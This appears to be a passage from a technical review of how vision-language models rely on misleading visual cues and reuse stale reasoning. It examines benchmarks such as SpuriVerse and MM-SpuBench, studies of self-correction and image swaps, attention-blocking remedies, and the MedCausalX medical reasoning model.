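The second step tests the first condition, and GPT-4o did poorly. The reviewers accepted only 11% of its suspected cases, even though the prompt gave it the correct answer, which a model in normal use wouldn't have. The prompt also told GPT-4o that the error was "most likely due to spurious correlation" and asked for the top two features. A model can nearly always name some conspicuous object in response to such a request. The 1,717 cases are therefore those where GPT-4o named a plausible cause, and they don't measure how often it takes shortcuts. The 124 confirmed cases don't measure that either, since GPT-4o may have overlooked others in the second step.

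The fifth step provides better evidence because it compares answers with and without the cue. But the image generator drew each scene separately, so the two sets differ in more than the cue and are not strictly counterfactual. Each set also has only ten images. A model that was right half the time regardless of the cue would have a 13% chance of passing the 30-point threshold by luck. With three such models, at least one would pass about a third of the time, if their errors are independent. Luck matters less when a model gets nearly all the images right or nearly all wrong, but a few of the 124 cases are probably not shortcuts. Some others are shortcuts only in a loose sense. For example, mistaking a mannequin for a real person can be a simple failure of recognition.

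### A warning before the answer

The "spurious-aware" prompt warns the model about spurious features associated with the answer options and asks it to describe them, then answer without relying on them. Yang and colleagues compared this prompt with one that allowed only a direct answer and one that asked for a chain of thought. They tested the prompts on the 124 original images, the 1,240 synthetic images with the cue, and 1,240 ordinary questions drawn at random from the same four benchmarks.

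| Model | Prompt | Original images | Synthetic images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 16.1% | 42.9% | 80.5% |
| | Chain of thought | 25.0% | 48.4% | 77.7% |
| | Warning | 41.9% | 58.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | Direct | 35.5% | 29.8% | 69.6% |
| | Chain of thought | 33.1% | 38.2% | 70.5% |
| | Warning | 50.0% | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Direct | 37.9% | 41.8% | 70.2% |
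| | Chain of thought | 37.9% | 48.8% | 74.7% |
| | Warning | 51.6% | 56.9% | 72.2% |

With the warning, GPT-4o's score on the original images rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, the largest improvement in the table but also the hardest to interpret. These images are in the benchmark because GPT-4o got them wrong, so its score was bound to start very low, and almost anything that made it change its answers would have raised it. Even with the warning, it scored about the same as random guessing (40.7%).

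Llama and Qwen were not used to choose the images, so their improvements are more informative. The estimates are still imprecise. With 124 questions, the 95% confidence interval for Llama's 50.0% runs from about 41% to 59%. Llama's starting point is also uncertain, because in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Yang and colleagues report 25.3% for Llama in their main comparison of models and 35.5% in the prompting experiment, on the same images.

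On the synthetic images, the warning improved accuracy by 15 to 23 points in all three models. Llama's two baselines there agree to within 0.1 points. Chain of thought alone produced 36% to 46% of the improvement, so a substantial part of the benefit may come from writing something before answering, whether or not it concerns misleading cues.

The warning changed accuracy on ordinary questions by less than two points. This is evidence against the idea that the warning makes models avoid the most obvious option. That option is usually right on ordinary questions, so avoiding it would have lowered accuracy sharply.

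Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is unlikely to be a general solution. They also tested o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. Without the warning, the two models scored 31.9% and 33.9% on the original images. Their scores on the synthetic images were the best of the 15 models, but only slightly above 50%.

### Fine-tuning on other cues

To find out whether training could do better, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on some of the cues and tested them on others. For example, a model might be trained on ski poles and tested on umbrellas. Each test set contained about 25 of the 124 cases, and the figures below are averages over five random splits.

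| Fine-tuning data | Llama, original images | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, original images | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

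Fine-tuning on the synthetic images improved accuracy on unfamiliar cues by 38 points for Llama and 43 for Qwen, compared with about 14 points from the warning. The training set contained fewer than 900 images, too few to teach a model what sunshine or skiing looks like. Llama and Qwen had probably already learned to recognize the real evidence (the fifth condition), but the warning had not made them use it.

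Along with this improvement, accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 16.6 points for Llama and 14.0 for Qwen. Fine-tuning itself is not the main reason for the drop, because training on ordinary questions lowered accuracy by only 2.2 and 1.4 points. Adding ordinary questions to the synthetic images roughly halved the drop but also lowered accuracy on unfamiliar cues by 8.8 points for Llama and 13.6 for Qwen. In another experiment, as Yang and colleagues gradually increased the share of misleading cases in the training data, both models got better at those cases and worse at ordinary questions.

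### A general skill or a habit of avoiding the obvious

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring a dominant cue and attending to the whole scene. In their view, ordinary accuracy fell because the models had relied on shortcuts for some of their correct answers.

Another possible explanation is that the model learns to reject the option suggested by the conspicuous object, without getting any better at reading the rest of the scene. That option is wrong in every misleading case in the training data. Testing on unfamiliar cues doesn't rule this out, because rejecting the suggested option works there too.

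The results do rule out the crudest version, in which the model abandons its first choice equally often on all questions. Let $A$ be its accuracy before fine-tuning, $s$ the share of questions on which it abandons its first choice, and $r$ the probability that it then finds the right answer if the first choice was wrong. Its new accuracy is

$$A'=A(1-s)+(1-A)\,s\,r.$$

Llama's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%, which implies that $s$ is between 0.23 and 0.36, depending on $r$. If Llama had abandoned its first choice at the same rate on the original, misleading images, its accuracy there would have risen from 41.6% to at most 48%, but it rose to 80.0%. Llama must therefore have changed its answers much more often on the misleading images than on ordinary ones, so it had learned to tell them apart to some extent.

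A subtler version is still possible, in which the model has learned to detect a conspicuous object that suggests one option and then choose another. This would explain both the improvement and the loss, since on many ordinary questions the conspicuous object does suggest the right answer. One could test this with images in which the cue and the answer agree, such as a person holding an umbrella in the rain. A model with the general skill would still answer "rainy", while a model that had learned to avoid the cue would choose something else. None of the three test sets isolates such images.

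The difference would matter in a hospital because some patients with a chest drain still have a collapsed lung, and a model that had learned to avoid the diagnosis associated with drains could miss it.

It is also unclear whether either the skill or the habit extends to very different kinds of cues, such as the faint signature a scanner leaves across a whole X-ray. About 70% of the 124 cases involve either objects that often appear together or objects that dominate the image. The test cues were new, but most were probably similar in kind to those in training.

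### Telling a model what kind of cue to expect

*MM-SpuBench* (2024) describes another benchmark, with 2,400 multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of cue, including background, lighting and relative size. The researchers used images that CLIP had misclassified, but required the correct class to be fairly high in CLIP's ranking to exclude images with wrong labels or too little visible evidence. GPT-4V then listed features of the correct class and of CLIP's wrong guesses, and used them to write questions. In one example, a person holds a boot next to toiletries in a bathroom. The right answer is footwear, and one wrong option is a container for liquids.

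Six commercial models answered the questions twice. The second time, the researchers told each model which kind of cue was involved and asked it to reason about which features were essential and which were spurious.

| Model | Question only | With the kind of cue and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.1% | 47.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52.1% | 54.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 74.8% | 72.1% |
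| Claude 3 Opus | 77.2% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4V | 80.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 77.1% |

Three models improved and three got worse, and the average fell from 70.2% to 69.5%. The paper emphasises the gains of GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus and concludes that such information helps the most advanced models. But GPT-4o, which started with a higher score than Claude 3 Opus, did not benefit. The test was also unusually favourable to reflection, because a model in normal use would have to work out what kind of cue to look for.

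An error on this benchmark doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut. CLIP failed on every image, so the images may simply be difficult, and the benchmark has no matching images without the cue for comparison. Yang and colleagues describe the task as choosing the feature that best identifies an object, and point out that a model may choose a spurious feature even if it recognised the object by an essential one.

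The same doubt applies to the features a model lists in response to the "spurious-aware" prompt. A model might list the umbrella because umbrellas are a well-known misleading cue, even though its answer depended on something else in the image.

### Newer and larger models

The "spurious-aware" results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The few newer results on related tests are mixed. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports unmodified models' scores on MM-SpuBench as a baseline for a retraining method. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.8% and the newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 60.1%, both below GPT-4V's score two years earlier. These are small models, so their scores are weak evidence of what the largest current models can do.

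Comparisons between the two papers are also unreliable. A version of LLaVA-1.6 with about 7 billion parameters scored 59.7% in the 2026 paper and 32.6% in the original. The two teams may have used different prompts or model versions. The 27-point gap is larger than any effect of prompting on this benchmark.

In the original results, larger open models generally did better. *MM-SpuBench* reports 50.1% for a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 and 74.7% for one with 34 billion. This may reflect a better general ability to answer difficult questions, not just less reliance on shortcuts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) examines 194 matching models from 16 families. As its title indicates, greater size did not solve the problem there. Prompted reflection can't help matching models either, because they don't write text.

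### Reviewing an answer without feedback

Both the "spurious-aware" prompt and the hint in MM-SpuBench come before the answer. A model reviewing an answer it has already given must meet the third condition, which is to recognise that something went wrong. Rereading the answer doesn't test what it depended on, as editing the X-ray and asking again would.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of review on text-only questions. The model answered a question, criticised its answer and then answered again. In one version, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. In the other, the model received no feedback.

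| Model and questions | First answer | After one review, no feedback | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 85.5% |

With the answer key, accuracy can't fall, because the model only gets another attempt when it is wrong. Earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on the key. Without the key, accuracy fell in all four cases. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

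The wrong options in the common-sense questions often seem plausible. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's performance collapsed on these questions partly because the request for a review pushed it towards a different option. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.5%, 74.5% or 81.5% after one round, depending on which of three review prompts was used.

A prompt that merely pushes a model away from its first answer will raise accuracy if most first answers are wrong, as they are on SpuriVerse's original images, and lower it if most are right. A fair test of reflection on shortcuts must therefore include ordinary questions, as Yang and colleagues' test does.

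Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent gains from self-correction came from new information in the review prompt. On a constrained writing task, earlier researchers had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues gave the model more complete instructions at the start, it scored 81.8 without any review, and a review lowered the score to 75.1. The same reasoning favours warning a model about misleading cues before it answers, rather than during a review, if the user already knows what the cues are.

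These models are old, but a more recent medical study had similar results. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to review their own answers up to ten times. In each round, the model either accepted its previous answer or wrote new reasoning and a new answer. The questions had no images and came from American medical licensing exams (MedQA), Spanish specialist exams (HeadQA) and research abstracts (PubMedQA).

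| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-4o, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA | 244 | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

The changes are small. GPT-4o answered two fewer questions correctly on HeadQA and about 13 more on MedQA. More rounds didn't reliably help. Accuracy usually levelled off after a few rounds, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MedQA went up and down.

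At the first review, GPT-4o accepted its initial answer more than 85% of the time on every benchmark. On PubMedQA, 29.2% of its initial answers were wrong, but it revised fewer than 15% of all its answers. Even if it had revised only wrong answers, it would have accepted almost half of its errors.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that the models may have defended their first interpretation instead of challenging it, which would be a failure of the fourth condition. The review prompt included the model's previous answer and reasoning, so the cause could partly have been stale reasoning, which is earlier text that stays in the context and steers the later answer. Zhan and colleagues did not test shortcuts directly. They asked the models about factual errors and logical flaws, and a shortcut may involve neither. For example, "The X-ray shows a drain, and drains are used to treat pneumothorax" is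 true and sounds reasonable.

### Knowing what counts as evidence

The second condition is hard to satisfy because detecting a shortcut often requires the same knowledge of what usually goes together as taking one. In *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification*, An, Kim and Yoon (2026) had VLMs check labels from a separate image classifier. In one example, the classifier labelled an image "bathing cap" because of a man's cap in the background. GPT-4V rejected the label, with the explanation that the cap seemed to be part of a uniform and the man was not near water.

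The rejection was right, since the correct label was "microphone". But the reasoning relied partly on the setting, and would also have led the model to reject a real bathing cap worn in an unusual place. A model that reviews an X-ray in this way might repeat the drain shortcut by rejecting a correct diagnosis of pneumothorax because the patient has no drain.

An and colleagues report that this kind of checking improved accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, even though VLMs are usually worse than specialised classifiers at naming what an image shows. They suggest that the projector translates the image into something close to a list of words. When they extracted the most important words from the image tokens and gave the language model only those words, it produced similar answers.

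If this is right, a VLM may have enough information to reject an implausible label but not to make a fine visual distinction. A drain is easier to put into words than the edge of a collapsed lung, so the language model may receive the misleading cue more clearly than the evidence. However, An and colleagues used everyday images, and medical encoders may behave differently.

A warning is most likely to help when the cue is visible and has a name, such as a drain, a pen mark or a metal marker, because a model can follow an instruction to ignore it. A model can't list differences in sharpness or compression that it has never learned to describe, even if they affect its answer.

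The fifth condition is probably the weakest for X-rays. SpuriVerse includes only cases in which at least one model did clearly better without the cue, so some model could usually use the real evidence. But in Lee and colleagues' test with misleading notes, even the best of the ten VLMs identified the right finding from the X-ray alone in little more than a third of cases. If a model can't recognise a finding, a warning won't change that, and its answer about the lung would be close to a guess even if it ignored the drain.

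## Why a second look often repeats the first answer

After a VLM writes that an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, that sentence stays in its context when a user asks it to look again. The model can then repeat the finding from its own text instead of re-examining the image. Stale reasoning is earlier reasoning that steers a later answer in this way.

A model learns a shortcut in training, so the shortcut can affect any conversation. Stale reasoning arises within one conversation and doesn't carry over to the next, but it can block the correction of both visual and text-side shortcuts. Suppose a model has reported a pneumothorax because of a chest drain, and has supported this by describing a lung edge that isn't there. If a user then tells the model to ignore the drain, the false description of the lung edge is still in the context and still supports the old answer.

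### Changing the image after the model has reasoned about it

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VisualSwap, a test in which the earlier reasoning no longer fits the image. It uses 800 pairs of images, 200 from each of four benchmarks of mathematical and general academic problems. Annotators chose the detail that determines the answer and used an image generator to change it, for example from a 50° angle to a 60° one. The question still makes sense for the edited image but has a different answer. Five volunteers checked 50 pairs each and found the relevant difference every time.

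The test has three steps:

1. The model receives the edited image and the question, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The researchers replace the edited image with the original, keep the reasoning, and add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the figure again."
3. The model processes the new image from scratch and continues writing from that sentence.

A model that actually re-examines the image should do about as well as it does without any earlier reasoning. Shi and colleagues tested 15 VLMs, including "thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering, and "instruct" versions, which usually answer more directly. For four of the models, they also tried a variant in which the user sent a new message asking the model to look again.

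| Model | No earlier reasoning | After the swap | After the swap, with a new user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

All 15 models did worse after the images were swapped. When the models answered without earlier reasoning, no model's accuracy differed by more than 6.3 points between the two images of a pair, so the new images were not the reason for the drop.

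Thinking models usually lost more than instruct models, probably because they write more. When Shi and colleagues kept only the first quarter of the large thinking model's reasoning, its accuracy was 67.5%, about midway between its accuracy with none of the reasoning and with all of it. One exception is a thinking model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost 21.8 points, hardly more than the 19.3 that Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself lost.

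Shi and colleagues also conclude that larger models are no better protected. The large thinking model lost more than the small one (54.6 points against 39.4), mainly because it started from a higher score. After the swap, both were right about a third of the time.

One proposed explanation for the failure is a lack of attention to the image. In one layer of the large thinking model, a measure of attention to the image rose by 2.21 after the user's message but by only 1.07 after the model's own statement. However, the resulting attention levels were much closer, at 2.85 and 2.41, and in another layer they were almost identical, even though the accuracies were 51 points apart. Doubling the weight on the image provides stronger evidence, because it raised the small thinking model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%. Attention to the image therefore matters, but it probably isn't the whole explanation.

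### What the model reuses

In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the same 800 pairs to find out which part of the old reasoning affects the new answer. They call the effect a "textual shortcut", but this report classes it as stale reasoning because no model learned it in training. They tested 16 VLMs and kept only the pairs where the model answered correctly about both images when shown each one separately, so a wrong answer after the swap is unlikely to mean that the problem was too hard. This left 4,159 combinations of model and pair.

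If $y_i$ is the right answer for the current image, $y_i^-$ the right answer for the earlier image and $r_i$ the model's response after the swap, the two main measures are

$$\text{Visual update rate}=\frac{\#\{i: r_i \text{ matches } y_i\}}{N},\qquad \text{Prior-answer rate}=\frac{\#\{i: r_i \text{ matches } y_i^-\}}{N}.$$

Another language model judged the matches. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a response can match neither answer.

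Fan and colleagues then edited the old reasoning to remove the sentences that contained evidence. A program selected any sentence with a number, an answer option, a visual term such as "angle" or a reasoning word such as "therefore". For comparison, they removed a similar amount of other text.

| Old reasoning | Visual update rate | Prior-answer rate | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 14.3% | 78.8% | 8.4% |
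| Other text removed | 15.8% | 77.1% | 8.6% |
| Evidence removed | 59.5% | 14.6% | 26.5% |

Removing the evidence raised the visual update rate by 43.8 points more than removing other text did, and the effect was positive in all 16 models.

Removing the final statement of the old answer mattered much less. To measure this, the researchers compared how probable each model found the two answers. If $\ell(a)$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in answer $a$, the preference for the current answer is

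$$m=\ell(y)-\ell(y^-).$$

Removing the evidence raised $m$ by 2.01 compared with removing other text. This multiplied the current answer's per-token probability, relative to the old one, by about 7.5 ($e^{2.01}\approx7.5$). Removing the final statement raised $m$ by only 0.07, a factor of about 1.08.

This doesn't completely separate the evidence from the answer. A sentence such as "so the angle is 60°" contains both, and the program counts it as evidence. Deleting the final statement therefore leaves it in place, while deleting the evidence removes it. In a mathematical solution, the program may also count most of the text as evidence, leaving too little for a fair comparison. Reversing the order of the evidence sentences avoids both problems because it deletes nothing. It raised the visual update rate by 5.8 points on average, so the models seem to rely partly on the old argument, not just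 on isolated facts or numbers.

The absolute rates are less reliable than these differences. In this experiment, the models updated their answers in 14.3% of cases when the old reasoning was left intact, but Fan and colleagues report elsewhere that ordinary reflection corrected 59.1% of the same 4,159 cases. They describe the two procedures in nearly the same terms, and the gap is too large to be explained by different weighting of the models.

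### Whether a corrected answer stays corrected

Even when a model gives the right answer for the new image, its old reasoning is still in its context. Fan and colleagues tested whether this reasoning still affected the model in the 2,456 cases that ordinary reflection had corrected. Each context contained the current image, the question and the new reasoning that led to the right answer, and half also contained the old reasoning. The researchers deleted the evidence from the new reasoning and let the model continue.

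| Context | Old answer, new reasoning intact | Old answer, evidence deleted from new reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Without the old reasoning | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| With the old reasoning | 9.8% | 69.0% |

Deleting the evidence made the old answer more common in both contexts, but the increase was 53.4 points larger when the old reasoning was present. All 16 models showed a larger increase with the old reasoning than without it. A right answer after reflection therefore doesn't prove that the old reasoning has lost its influence.

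The test is severe because the only complete argument left in the context supported the old answer, although the current image was still available. When Fan and colleagues left the new reasoning intact and asked the question again, the history made the old answer only 1.0 point more common.

Follow-up calculations were more easily disrupted. For example, when models that had corrected themselves were asked to double the correct number, they were right 19.0 percentage points less often with the history than without it. They were hardly more likely to double the old number, so the history seems to have disrupted the calculation without making models start from the old number. A neutral history that contained no evidence also lowered accuracy by about 6 points, so some of the loss comes from the longer conversation.

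### Blocking attention to the old reasoning

The remedy that Fan and colleagues propose leaves the old reasoning in the conversation but prevents the model from using it. In the language model, the attention weight that position $q$ in the text gives to an earlier position $k$ is

$$A_{qk}=\frac{e^{L_{qk}+M_{qk}}}{\sum_{j\le q}e^{L_{qj}+M_{qj}}}$$

where $L_{qk}$ is a score computed by the network. The researchers add a new request to answer the question from the current image. They then set $M_{qk}$ to $-\infty$ whenever $q$ is in the new request or the new answer and $k$ is in the old reasoning, and to zero otherwise. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, the old reasoning gets no weight, and the remaining weights still add up to one.

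The block has to keep both the new request and the answer from accessing the old reasoning. Otherwise the network mixes that reasoning into its representation of the request, which can then influence the answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, blocking only the answer's access reduced old answers by 35.2 points but also reduced correct answers by 2.6 points.

The full method required no further training. The researchers tested it in 1,800 cases with five Qwen models:

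| Model | Visual update rate, before and after | Prior-answer rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, instruct | 23.6% → 42.3% | 41.2% → 9.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, instruct | 49.5% → 65.5% | 27.6% → 6.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 15.8% → 35.8% | 56.2% → 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, instruct | 59.0% → 74.2% | 19.6% → 1.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 31.8% → 53.8% | 47.2% → 1.6% |
| All cases | 35.3% → 53.6% | 39.2% → 3.7% |

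Repeats of the old answer fell by almost twice as much as right answers rose, because the share of responses that matched neither increased from 26.1% to 43.2%. Of the 696 cases where a model had repeated the old answer, 38.5% became right and 6.5% stayed the same. In most of the others, the model gave a new wrong answer or no clear answer. With the block, the models also failed to get right 17.6% of the 625 answers that ordinary reflection had corrected.

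Blocking the old reasoning removes the support for the old answer, but the model still has to solve the problem. It failed surprisingly often, given that it had solved every one of these problems when it saw the image without any history. Fan and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens and asked for a concise answer, which may partly explain the failures, since thinking models often need more tokens than that. After the block, the smaller thinking model gave neither the old answer nor the correct one in about 63% of cases, compared with about 24% for the larger instruct model.

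When the old reasoning is blocked, the new answer depends on little more than the image, the question and the new request. A user can create nearly the same situation without access to the model's internals by starting a new conversation, but blocking keeps the rest of the conversation available.

### Whether a new message is enough

A model's own statement that it will check the image has almost no effect. Fan and colleagues replaced that statement with "Let me continue the reasoning" in four Qwen3-VL models, and the visual update rate changed by no more than 0.8 points.

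The effect of a user's message is less clear. Shi and colleagues found that it restored most of the lost accuracy, but that its two parts did much less separately. For the large thinking model, a real user message gave 85.4%. Inserting the markers of a new user turn without any text gave 37.9%, and an unusual warning about a mismatched image, without a new turn, gave 47.8%.

Fan and colleagues, by contrast, report no reliable gain when they used their new request without the block. The visual update rate rose by 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −2.3 to 8.2), and old answers became 19.5 points more common. But this result comes from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a simple program scored the responses. On the main results, that kind of scoring differed from the language-model judge's on 26% of the responses.

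Another of their experiments showed the model its old reasoning as a finished answer, then gave it the current image and the question in a new message. Qwen2.5-VL-7B updated its answer in 48.4% of cases, about twice its rate under ordinary reflection. The rates for the four Qwen3-VL models changed by between −4.6 and +6.8 points. The sets of problems differed slightly, but not enough to explain why a new message helped the small thinking model so much in one study and so little in the other. Limits on response length may be part of the reason. Until the cause is clear, starting a new conversation is safer than asking for a second look in the old one.

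### Ordinary errors and medical questions

Stale reasoning also matters when the image stays the same. Fan and colleagues collected questions that four Qwen3-VL models had answered wrongly in normal use and asked the models to try again. The models corrected between 20.8% and 42.3% of the errors with their faulty reasoning in the context, and between 46.1% and 61.4% without it. The comparison includes only wrong first answers, so it doesn't count questions answered correctly the first time that a fresh attempt would get wrong.

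Errors that disappear on a fresh attempt are probably not caused by a strong learned shortcut. A model that has learned to diagnose a pneumothorax from a drain will probably make the same mistake when it starts again, because the drain will still be in the image. The swap experiments also differ from this case because they use mathematical or academic problems that the models could solve from the image alone. With an X-ray, the model may never have learned to recognise the lung's edge.

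A milder remedy keeps the reasoning available. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) let a model finish its reasoning and intervene only while it writes its final answer. They shift a limited share of its attention from the most recent reasoning and the option it favours to the parts of the image most relevant to the question. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points across six models and five general benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method corrected between 7.2% and 17.8% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made between 1.4% and 3.4% of right answers wrong. These gains are much smaller than those from blocking, but Pan and colleagues used ordinary questions, where much of the reasoning is sound and worth keeping.

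The closest medical evidence comes from Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*. They had two medical VLMs, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, answer questions about radiology images from VQA-RAD. With the image unchanged, a language model then changed one clinical detail in each model's reasoning, such as the side of the body or whether a finding was present, so that the reasoning implied a different answer.

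When the edited text replaced the model's own reasoning, LLaVA-Med gave the answer implied by the edit in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma in 61.6%. When the same text appeared in the prompt as "evidence", the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%. LLaVA-Med in particular was therefore much more likely to follow a statement it appeared to have just written. Labelling the prompt text as the model's "own earlier finding" did not have this effect, and made LLaVA-Med less likely to follow it.

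Both models followed the text even more often when a grey image replaced the scan, which suggests that the scan had sometimes kept them from doing so. Bhowal and colleagues treat a changed answer as a sign of faithful reasoning, because it shows that the answer depends partly on the written explanation. This dependence is a problem for a doctor who asks for a second look, because a false finding in the first explanation can determine the second answer even when the scan contradicts that finding.

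## Training a model to check its own reasoning

A prompt can only use the checking ability a model already has. Training a model to reflect is meant to build that ability, and might also teach the model to abandon stale reasoning instead of repeating it. But this training always adds new data, and fine-tuning on SpuriVerse's misleading images already raised accuracy much more than a warning did. A higher score after reflection training could therefore come from the checking or from the extra data.

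### A flawed chain followed by its correction

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Learn to Ask Why*, present MedCausalX, a medical VLM built on Qwen2.5-VL. It reasons in a fixed order: it locates the relevant anatomy ($A$), describes any pathology there ($P$) and then gives a diagnosis ($Y$). For an image $I$ and a question $q$, this gives

$$p(A,P,Y\mid I,q)=p(A\mid I,q)\;p(P\mid A,I,q)\;p(Y\mid A,P,I,q).$$

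The equation is only the chain rule of probability, which holds for any three variables in any order, although Lin and colleagues present it as a causal structure. Its last term still contains the image, so a chest drain in the image could affect the diagnosis directly, whatever the model has written about the lung.

The training data, CRMed, contain 89,342 images and 267,128 samples of reasoning. In some samples, the researchers deliberately introduced a mistake in the location or in the pathology. Each training sequence combines a flawed chain of reasoning with a correct one:

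$$(I,\;q,\;c,\;R_{\text{flawed}},\;v,\;R_{\text{correct}},\;y)$$

Here $c$ is a special token that starts the first analysis, $v$ is a "verify" token that starts the check, and $y$ is the right answer. After training, the model produces $v$ itself and then writes its check.

In this format, the first reasoning chain is always wrong. The sequences therefore contain no examples of checking a sound chain and leaving it alone, even though the stated aim is to teach the model when a correction is needed.

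Training begins with three supervised passes through CRMed, in which the model learns to reproduce the locations, reasoning and answers. The researchers then pair wrong responses with correct ones. To find where a wrong response first goes astray, they compare it with the reference step by step, using a similarity score $S$ between 0 and 1:

$$t_{\text{fail}}=\min\{t\in\{1,2\}:S(Y^{t}_{\text{wrong}},Y^{t}_{\text{reference}})<0.7\}$$

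There are only two steps to choose from. The two responses in a pair share everything before the failed step, so the model learns from what comes after it. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(Y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(Y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

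where $Y_w$ is the correct continuation, $Y_l$ the wrong one, $x$ everything that precedes them, $\pi_\theta$ the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference copy, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta=0.1$. The loss falls when the correct continuation gains probability relative to the wrong one.

The last stage is 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, the method that compares several responses to the same question. The reward has three parts:

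$$R=R_{\text{accuracy}}+R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{consistency}}$$

The accuracy reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the format reward is the share of tokens that fit the required format. For the consistency reward, GPT-4o gives yes-or-no judgements on whether each step follows from the one before and whether the check corrected the error. This reward is the average of those judgements.

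Under this formula, a wrong answer with perfect format and reasoning that GPT-4o accepts earns 2, the same as a right answer for which GPT-4o rejects every step. GPT-4o checks only how the written steps fit together, not what the answer depended on, so coherent reasoning can earn the full consistency reward even if the model relied on a shortcut such as a drain.

### "Shortcuts" made by moving boxes

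CRMed contains two types of flawed reasoning chain. To make a "shortcut" sample, Lin and colleagues took the box around an anatomical structure, shifted it by up to 50 pixels and rescaled it by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. The other type has a correct location but the wrong pathology. Neither type involves drains, markers or any other known misleading cue.

Most of the moved boxes are slightly wrong. The researchers required an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.7 between the old and new boxes. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A 400-by-400-pixel box that moves 50 pixels sideways has an IoU of $350/450=0.78$ and passes. If it also moves 50 pixels down, the IoU drops to 0.62 and the sample fails.

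Training on these samples should teach a model to place boxes more precisely. This could indirectly reduce shortcut learning, since a model that has to locate the lung's edge may rely on it more when diagnosing. But a model can draw a perfect box around the left lung and still diagnose a pneumothorax from the drain inside that box, and the box samples wouldn't teach it that this is a mistake.

The written checks can also go beyond what the image shows. In one published example, the question is whether an abdominal section includes the cardia, the part of the stomach nearest the gullet. MedCausalX describes a change of cell type there, which is textbook anatomy but visible only under a microscope. Its check then confirms that the stomach lining is intact.

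### MedCausalX's results

Lin and colleagues tested the largest version of MedCausalX, with 32 billion parameters, on SLAKE, VQA-RAD, PathVQA and PMC-VQA. They also fine-tuned two earlier medical reasoning models, MedVLM-R1 and Med-R1, using the same base model. The hallucination rate below is the share of things mentioned in a response that appear neither in the image nor in the reference answer.

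| Model | Average accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.9% | 65.0% |
| Med-R1, fine-tuned | 78.4% | 48.5% |
| MedVLM-R1, fine-tuned | 79.1% | 47.1% |
| MedCausalX | 81.2% | 36.4% |

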